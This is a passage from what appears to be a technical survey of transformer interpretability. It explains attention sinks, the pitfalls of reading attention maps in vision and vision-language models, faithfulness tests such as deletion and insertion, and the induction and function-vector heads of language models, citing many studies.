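In many attention maps of language models, the first token receives the most attention, whatever it is. Developers often put a special marker there, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that this marker receives almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 16,128 attention heads. The marker is an attention sink, like BERT's separator token in the previous section.

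The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted to run language models on endless text. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use keeps growing. When Xiao and colleagues stored only those of the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 5 means roughly that the model is choosing among five equally likely tokens. When they stored the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, perplexity was 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly mattered.

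### How a head uses a sink

A query's weights sum to one even when no key is a useful match. If the head spread its weight evenly in that case, it would write an average of all the earlier values into the residual stream. With a sink, the head writes almost nothing, because the sink's key matches the query better than the other keys do, so the sink gets most of the weight, and its value is close to zero.

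In the first section's example, a fourth key took 0.83 of the weight and cut the first key's share from 0.67 to 0.11. If that fourth key belongs to a sink whose value is zero, deleting the sink makes the head output the same mixture of the other values at six times the strength. Removing the first tokens caused this kind of change in many heads at once in Xiao and colleagues' model.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and a very small one when it attends to BOS.

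According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), this kind of switch requires the sink's value to be near zero and its score to exceed the others for queries where the head should shut off. Softmax keeps every weight above zero, so the head can only approach a complete shutdown.

### Why one key matches so many queries

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The scores are high even though this key is much shorter than the keys of other tokens. The first token's value is also much shorter than other tokens' values.

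This direction is linked to a few very large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values above 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size is about 0.2. They occur in only two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

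Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these massive activations produce sinks. The MLP in one or two early layers adds the huge values to the stream, and they stay there until layers near the end cancel them. In between, each head receives the stream after normalisation, which rescales the whole vector. Suppose a sink's stream is (2000, 1, −1, 0.5). Rescaling it to a typical entry size of 1 gives about (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.0005). A different token with (2000, −3, 2, 1) gives about (2, −0.003, 0.002, 0.001), almost the same vector. Normalisation removes nearly everything specific to the token, so its key and value are almost constant across texts. Each head can then learn queries that match this key.

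The massive activations carry little information about the text, but the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 per cent, so the model evidently needs their constant values. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the sinks add nearly the same vector at every position, so a sink's contribution can be a small constant rather than exactly zero.

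Sinks can exist without massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed the massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained.

### By-product of the softmax or protection against mixing?

Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of the head's attention weight on average. The table shows the share of such heads for ordinary text, random tokens and a single repeated token.

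| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks form even when the text is meaningless. In the last three models, they disappear when the input is one token repeated. Every position then has the same vector, including the massive activations, so the attention weight spreads across all positions.

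Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters to find out what purpose a sink serves. In the standard design, 18 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token. When they gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero, 73 per cent of heads used that key as a sink and none used the first token, with no loss of performance. Adding an extra value without a key made almost no difference. When they made the fixed value large instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. The models were therefore using a key that could absorb attention weight without affecting the output.

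Gu and colleagues attribute this need at least partly to the softmax. They replaced it with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a low weight. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, and the massive activations disappeared. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 with the sigmoid and 3.07 with the softmax. In the small models, sinks returned when they made the sigmoid weights sum to one again.

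*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for a task in which a model must act only at a trigger token. A single-layer softmax model that does the task well must attend strongly to a sink token from all non-trigger positions. A model with ReLU attention, which doesn't normalise the weights, learns the task without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues ask instead why it is useful for heads to write so little. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this mixing. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed BOS.

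If sinks protect against over-mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns. Using a stricter threshold of 80 per cent of the weight, they counted sinks in 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. In 120-million-parameter models that they trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and common when they were longer.

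The two accounts are largely compatible, since the softmax can explain why an inactive head needs a sink and over-mixing can explain why so many heads are inactive. The sigmoid results don't rule out over-mixing, because a sigmoid head can limit mixing by lowering all its weights. The trend with size would be better evidence for over-mixing, but Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear trend only in Pythia. Removing BOS is also a crude test. In one of Barbero and colleagues' models, trained with BOS always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so a change might spread further just because the model no longer works properly.

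Sinks may arise without serving a purpose. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training with a softmax tends to concentrate the weights on a few tokens, which can produce sinks by itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed sinks without harming language modelling, so sinks are not necessary in every design.

### Giving heads another way to switch off

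If sinks serve to switch heads off, a separate off switch should make them unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests such a switch in models with 15 billion parameters. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the stream at the query's position. The table compares several versions, and its activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

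| Gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, separate gate for each dimension | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, same gate for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
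| Head output, gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is strong evidence for the switch account. A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact but still improves perplexity. The sink also largely remains when the heads share their gates or when the gate doesn't depend on the input, since neither version can switch off one head for one query. A gate on the values can't do this either, because it depends on the token being read. It removes most of the massive activations but not the sink, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without them.

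Results from 2026 are less uniform. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate on the attention output suppresses the sink in Pythia-410M. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a gate cut the largest activations from 74.9 to 36.2 but didn't reduce the attention weight on the sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that both gate-only designs kept a sink at the first token in models with 124 million parameters. Adding a slot to the softmax that can take weight but isn't a real token lowered the first token's share to 0.5 per cent. The gates and training set-ups differ between these experiments, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. A gate can make a sink unnecessary, but its design doesn't prevent training from producing one.

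Some released models already use these designs. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) finds weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next, which has gates, and none on real tokens in GPT-OSS, which has learned sink slots.

### Sinks in images

Vision Transformers have no causal mask, so the first patch isn't visible to more queries than any other. Their sinks appear in the background instead. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) found that about 2 per cent of patches in a large DINOv2 model had output vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These patches look very similar to their neighbours, as patches of clear sky do, and they receive much of the classification token's attention.

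Darcet and colleagues tested what these vectors contain by training simple classifiers on single patches. Classifiers given the long vectors were less accurate at predicting the patch's position than those given normal ones (22.8 against 41.7 per cent), but far more accurate at identifying the type of aircraft in the whole image (79.1 against 17.1 per cent). They concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and gave it extra learned tokens, called registers, for this purpose. In models trained with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. Registers also improved an object-finding method that uses DINOv2's features, from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent correct on one dataset, though they made it slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

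Sun, Chen and colleagues dispute the storage explanation. They replaced the registers' vectors in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removes all information about the current image. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. The classifiers of Darcet and colleagues show that the long patch vectors contain information about the image, but this test suggests that models with registers can classify an image without such information in the registers. The models could still use that information for other tasks.

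Registers can also be added without retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP appear to drive the long vectors. They moved these neurons' activity from the patches to an added blank token, and the long vectors and high attention moved with it. On the same object-finding task, this change raised DINOv2's score from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent of a model trained with registers. Switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 per cent, so this model also depends on its sinks. Jiang and colleagues could also arrange the long vectors in the shape of a heart, so a sink's position can have little to do with the picture.

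*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that registers reduce the long vectors, but that background patches can still score highly as representatives of the whole image for other reasons.

Models that answer questions about images have sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the same image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive high weight whether the word being processed is "knife" or "cup". These patches have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as in LLaMA-2, the language model on which LLaVA is built. Blocking attention from text tokens to these patches barely affected performance, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably. Removing BOS from a language model can be far more damaging, perhaps because LLaVA still has BOS as a sink when the patches are blocked.

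Some of these sinks may start in the image encoder, the Vision Transformer that processes the picture first. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes work that distinguishes between sinks inherited from the encoder and sinks that form in the language model. When Jiang and colleagues added a register to the encoder of a related LLaVA model, the language model's attention maps became cleaner and its average benchmark score stayed at 46.2.

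### What to discount in an attention map

High weight on a sink usually means that the head is writing little for that query, so it isn't evidence that the token influenced the answer. The first token, separators, full stops, line breaks and uniform patches can all be sinks, but a head may sometimes attend to a full stop for its content. Better signs of a sink than the type of token are that unrelated queries all attend to it, that its value vector is short, and that its residual stream has massive activations in the dimensions where the model usually has them.

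Deleting the sink from the plot and rescaling the other weights to sum to one hides how much the head writes. In the example above, a head with the same other scores but no sink would produce an identical map while writing six times as much. If the sink had 99 per cent of the weight, the rescaled map would still look the same, although the head would be almost inactive.

The rescaled weights describe a computation the model didn't perform. Models can fail when made to perform it, and Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5,158 in one such case. Kang and colleagues improved LLaVA's answers by moving weight from sinks to other patches, but only in heads they had selected for their focus on the image. When they moved weight this way in every head, the model could no longer answer and scored zero on all three benchmarks.

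Leaving the other weights at their original size avoids this error, but the limits described in the previous section still apply to them. Newer designs can hide an inactive head in other ways. If the softmax has an extra slot, the weights on real tokens can sum to nearly zero, and a plot that rescales each row conceals this. If the head has a gate, its attention map can show a sharp focus on a relevant word even when the gate blocks nearly all of the head's output. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was 0.116.

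## Do attention maps show what an image or vision-language model relied on?

An attention map over a photograph is easy to check by eye. If a Vision Transformer labels a photograph "dog" and the map covers the dog, the map seems to confirm that the model recognised the dog and not, say, the lawn. The best-known maps of this kind come from DINO, a method for training Vision Transformers without labels, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021).

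DINO gives two copies of a network different crops of the same image. The student copy learns to match the output of the teacher copy, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. The training uses no labels for what the image contains or where the objects are, but the classification token's attention weights in the last layer still trace the outlines of objects, and different heads cover different objects or parts.

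Caron and colleagues compared these maps with the outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC12, a standard set of photographs. They kept the patches that together held 60 per cent of the attention weight and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the area that map and object share divided by the area that either covers. A perfect match scores 100. DINO scored 45.9, a model trained on labels 27.3, and a random baseline 22.0. Yet the model trained on labels classified images slightly better than DINO (79.8 against 77.0 per cent), so a model can recognise objects well without producing a map that outlines them.

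A map may also be poor because it comes from the wrong layer or token. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that three other self-supervised methods produce maps about as good as DINO's. Late-layer maps were much worse in models trained on labels and in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, but maps from these models' early and middle layers came closer to DINO's. In CLIP's last layer, the average of the patch tokens' maps matched objects far better than the classification token's map did.

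These maps are useful for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Training a segmentation model normally requires people to outline the objects in many images by hand. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes methods that average DINO's maps over the heads and apply a threshold, which produces a mask without any labels. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) uses the classification token's attention for segmentation when only whole-image labels are available. Anyone can check a mask against the object, so it can be useful whether or not the model relied on that region.

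### Location, use and cause

Suppose a model assigns the label "seagull" to a photograph of a bird on a cliff, and the attention map outlines the bird. The map could support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the map locates the bird. Comparing the map with a hand-drawn outline is enough to test this.

A stronger claim is that the model uses what it reads from such regions. Testing this requires an intervention, such as blocking certain heads from reading the patches and checking whether the model's answers get worse over many images. Any large intervention can harm a model, so this one should do more damage than blocking other heads or other patches.

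The strongest claim is that the bird caused this particular answer. To test it, we have to remove the bird from this photograph and see whether the model still answers "seagull". The sea and the cliff might be enough for that answer, even though the model relies on the bird in most photographs.

Backup heads, which compensate for a removed head, can hide that head's effect in Vision Transformers too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* that removing a head can greatly change its layer's output but barely change the prediction.

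### Combining maps across layers

A map from the last layer shows only the last reading step, by which point each patch's vector contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W, with a row for each query. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so rollout mixes W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which represents a position keeping its own vector:

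A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Each entry of the result is a sum over all paths from an input patch to a final position, and each path contributes the product of its weights.

For example, take two layers and three positions: the classification token, a dog patch and a grass patch. In the first layer, the grass patch gives 0.8 of its attention to the dog and 0.2 to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.2 to the dog and 0.8 to the grass. Mixing with the identity matrix changes the grass patch's row to 0.4 for the dog and 0.6 for itself. The classification token's row becomes 0.5 for itself, 0.1 for the dog and 0.4 for the grass. Rollout then gives:

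dog: 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26

grass: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

classification token: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

The last-layer map gives the grass four times as much weight as the dog. Rollout gives the dog slightly more, because the vector at the grass position already contained information from the dog.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. But in a larger model that classifies film reviews, both had almost no correlation with gradients (0.09 and 0.13).

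Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of information that moves, so it counts a sink's full weight even if the sink's value is near zero. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the identity matrix, though a layer may change the stream a lot or hardly at all. Rollout produces the same map whichever label we want to explain.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses some of these problems with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the score for one label and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer according to their contributions. The paper's method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, which indicates whether a larger weight would raise or lower the label's score. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over heads, and combines the layers much as rollout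 does. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the method can produce a different map for each label. AttnLRP (2024) adds rules for passing relevance back through the softmax and through the product of weights and values.

| Method | Includes values and MLPs | Treatment of evidence against the label | Specific to one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | No | Not separated from evidence for it | No |
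| Rollout | No | Not separated from evidence for it | No |
| LRP with gradients | Yes, through relevance | Removed | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Kept as negative relevance | Yes |

None of these methods explains why a head attended where it did. Rollout and the gradient method take the attention pattern as given. AttnLRP does pass relevance to the queries and keys, but its map has only one number per input token, so it doesn't show which properties matched.

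### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests check whether a map ranks regions by their effect on the output. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-ranked patches first and record the model's confidence at each step. If the ranking is good, confidence falls quickly, so the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked patches first. A good ranking then makes confidence rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

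Rollout often does badly on tests of faithfulness. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches of an image from most to least important, then in the reverse order. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, with higher scores being better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and BiCAM, the paper's own method, 0.38. On a two-class task with PASCAL VOC photographs, rollout scored 0.15, LRP 0.40 and BiCAM 0.46.

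Rollout can even do worse than the raw weights. In *GLIMPSE* (2025), which tests a vision-language model, rollout had a worse deletion score than raw attention on all three versions of the measure. On one version, where lower is better, rollout scored 0.90, raw attention 0.72, and maps of where people looked 0.59. The causal mask may be partly responsible. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in models with such a mask.

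*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a favourable result for rollout, in which a small Vision Transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion score of either family of convolutional networks. But this compares different models as well as different maps, and a model that loses confidence easily when pixels are removed will get a low deletion score even with a mediocre map. Comparing each map with a random order on the same model helps separate the map's effect from the model's. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) makes this comparison and found that relevance-based maps improved on random ones by 0.20 in the insertion test.

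A more basic objection to the deletion test is that it creates images unlike any the model saw in training. If part of an image is blacked out, the model may lose confidence because of the black square itself rather than because of what it covers. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine ways of filling in the removed parts of images for a Vision Transformer, using 6,000 explanations. The deletion test's ranking of explanation methods depended too much on the filling to be reliable, and the insertion test's ranking was only slightly more stable.

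In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined this problem in medical imaging. Their model classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and for three methods that use gradients for a chosen label.

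| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The best method beats a random order by only 0.009 when removed patches are replaced with black, but by 0.176 when they are hidden with attention masking. The first gap is probably small because the model loses confidence whichever patches are removed first. The order of the top two methods also depends on how patches are removed, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them may be noise. Attention masking avoids strange pixel values, but a model that has always received every patch may not respond normally when some are missing.

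Plain attention maps were better than chance in this test. With attention masking, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413. Grad-CAM did better, but unlike the attention maps, it uses the label being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three labels, its score worsened to 0.475. Part of its advantage seems to come from using the label, though the averaged version also handled negative gradients differently.

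In one illustrated malignant case, every method with access to the label highlighted the lesion, although the methods' overall scores differed widely. A clinician couldn't have told from that picture which map was the most faithful. The model was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models.

### Heads that find the object in a question

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into tokens, which a language model processes along with the text. The attention from text to image is noisy when averaged over all heads, but Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that a few individual heads locate the object that the text describes.

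They looked for these heads using attention from the last text token. A head had to put enough of its attention on the image (at least 24 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and that attention had to form compact clusters. They measured compactness by spatial entropy, which is 0 if all the above-average patches form one cluster and about 1.1 if they form three equal ones. Across 1,000 images, they counted how often each head was among the ten most compact, then kept the three with the highest counts.

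The combined map of these three heads gives a box around the object, which counts as correct if its Jaccard similarity with the true box is at least 50 per cent. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, 87.2 per cent of the boxes were correct on the RefCOCO dataset. A similar model trained to locate objects reached 87.8 per cent, and the best earlier method without such training reached 65.0 per cent. Kang and colleagues obtained similar results with most of the ten models they tried. Accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent when they chose the heads with the most compact attention separately for each image, because a compact cluster isn't always on the right object.

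These results are strong evidence that the heads locate objects, but they don't show that the model needs the heads to answer questions. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B needs heads chosen in this way. They selected sets of 100 heads based on the heads' attention to a target region, varying the images, the wording of the question and the tokens whose attention they measured. They then stopped each set from reading the image and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop for an unrelated image.

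Blocking the heads selected by the attention of the question's own tokens, with prompts such as "Find the truck.", lowered the probability by about 0.12. Blocking random sets of heads from the same layers, 250 sets in all, hardly changed it. No set selected by the last token's attention had a larger effect than the random sets, and neither did the 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall. This raises doubts about heads found from the last token, such as Kang and colleagues', but Kadir and Sonntag used a different selection rule and different models. Also, in another model, Qwen3.5-9B, blocking a set of last-token heads did lower the probability, by 0.22.

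Researchers can also test heads by steering their attention. *Gaze Heads* (2026) forces selected heads to attend to one panel of a comic strip. Kadir and Sonntag report that the model's answer followed that panel 83.1 per cent of the time. The rate with randomly chosen heads was much lower. But when Kadir and Sonntag used the same steering strength on grids of four photographs, none of their selected sets steered answers better than random sets from the same layers. The tasks differ, and a pilot suggested that some selected sets may do better than random when the steering is weaker. Even successful steering shows only that the heads can change an answer, not that they normally contribute much to it.

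A head must also output useful information from the place it attends to. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave models several images and a question about one of them. With ten images, a single head's attention could identify the right one in 79 to 84 per cent of cases. They then trained a small network to identify the image from each head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were among the 100 best by both attention and output. Removing these heads lowered accuracy most consistently, while removing heads that were good by only one measure had weaker or less consistent effects.

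Selecting heads by intervention avoids relying on attention alone. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect and found that removing the top ones reduced accuracy at locating objects far more than removing the same number of low-ranked heads. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the 20 vision heads that contributed most lowered the share of accurate captions from 83 to 66 per cent, while removing five lowered it only to 81 per cent.

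Which heads matter also depends on the question. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) painted an object out of an image, then restored the heads' original activations one at a time. Of the ten heads that did most to recover the object's coordinates, only two or three were among the top ten for answering a question about its position relative to something else. A map that locates the object may therefore come from a head with little effect on the answer.

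### The right region and the wrong answer

Models can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several families of models on images in which people had marked the part needed to answer a question. The deeper layers gave much more attention to that part than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gave wrong answers about altered pictures of familiar things, such as animals with three legs, even though it attended to the altered details.

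The mismatch can also appear in a model's written reasoning. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 pairs of images that differ in an object's colour, position or presence. It describes cases in which the attention map covers the changed region but the text states the wrong attribute, and others in which the map misses the region altogether. The examples don't establish how common either failure is.

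Liu and colleagues conclude that models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Attention weights alone don't establish this, because a head can attend to a region without extracting the detail that the question requires. Even if the head does extract it, later layers may override it with what the model learned from text. In both cases, the map can correctly show where the evidence is without showing why the model made the error.

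The map can still help correct the error. Liu and colleagues selected the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions, highlighted the part of each new image where those layers' attention was concentrated, and gave the model the highlighted image with the same question. This improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training.

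## What do the heads of language models match on?

Researchers have worked out which properties of a query and a key produce a match in some language model heads. They trace what earlier layers add to the query or the key, then change that information and check whether the head reads from a different position.

### Matching on distance

The simplest match depends only on position. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is. In models with rotary encoding (RoPE), it can do this using the pairs of query and key entries that rotate fastest. The fastest pair rotates by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token. Suppose these entries are the same for every token before rotation, and the head's weights set the query and key one radian apart so that the rotation aligns them at a distance of one token. The previous token then gets the maximum score,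 which we can set to 1. On that scale, the current token and the token two places back score 0.54, and the token three places back scores −0.42. The pattern repeats about every six tokens, so the head needs several pairs with different speeds to exclude more distant tokens.

The slow pairs are better suited to matching content. The slowest pair in the first section's example turns by about 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens, which weakens the match between two aligned vectors by only 1 per cent. In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2025) found that positional heads in Gemma 7B rely on the fast pairs, while the slow pairs mostly carry content. They warn that the slow pairs become unreliable in long texts. Over 10,000 tokens, the pair in the example turns by 76 degrees and the match falls to 24 per cent of its original strength.

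Some designs separate position from content explicitly. In multi-head latent attention, which the DeepSeek models use, each key has a rotary part for position and a content part that the model computes from a compressed vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained such a model with 114 million parameters on web text, code and children's stories. They trained simple classifiers on the compressed vector and on the full residual stream. In layer 12, classifiers on either vector could tell whether a token referred to a character with 95.5 per cent accuracy. The classifier on the compressed vector was less accurate at predicting which sixteenth of the passage the token came from (21.7 against 37.2 per cent). Guessing would give about 6 per cent, so the compressed vector still contained some information about position.

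### Matching on the preceding token

Previous-token heads are more useful in combination with other heads. The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursleys", which ends in the tokens "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears for the second time, an induction head can predict "leys" with the help of an earlier head:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the first "leys" reads from "urs" and adds information about "urs" to the stream at "leys".
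2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "urs" encodes "urs". The key at the first "leys" now encodes "preceded by urs", so the two match. The head reads from "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's key. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on "urs", it adds W_OV x_urs to the stream at "leys", where W_OV is the matrix of its OV circuit. Leaving out normalisation, the induction head's score is:

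score = x_urs^T W_QK (x_leys + W_OV x_urs) / √d_head

= (x_urs^T W_QK x_leys + x_urs^T W_QK W_OV x_urs) / √d_head

The first term compares "urs" with "leys", and there is no particular reason for these to match, while the second compares "urs" with itself. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that the matrices in the second term tend to produce a high score when a token is compared with itself. An attention map would show only the link from "urs" to "leys", not that the earlier "urs" caused it.

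GPT-2 appears to have a second route that changes the query instead of the key. An earlier head at the second "urs" attends to the first "urs" and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one to match the position of "leys". This works only if the residual stream contains position information.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from knowledge of ordinary language. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the predicted probability that the same token comes next.

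They then examined how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads, which fits the account above, since an induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to prepare its keys.

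The model also began to make the mistakes that induction would cause. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The shared timing could still have another cause, such as the model learning to combine heads in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

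new key at position j = a × (key at j) + (1 − a) × (key at j − 1)

Here a is a learned number between 0 and 1. The change gives each key information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

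Some induction heads match on more than exact tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that works across languages. When the model processes a French or German translation of an English sentence, the head attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. Another head handled lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct earlier positions. These heads may compare categories or meanings the way simpler heads compare tokens, but Olsson and colleagues did not trace their queries and keys.

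### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning more often means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. Another kind of head, the function-vector head, contributes to this. Its output encodes the task, and adding the combined output of several such heads to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in GPT-J, the heads with the largest effect attend most to the answers in the examples, which can make them look like induction heads on an attention map. But several of them don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so something other than induction must direct their attention.

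Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the others. In most models, however, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

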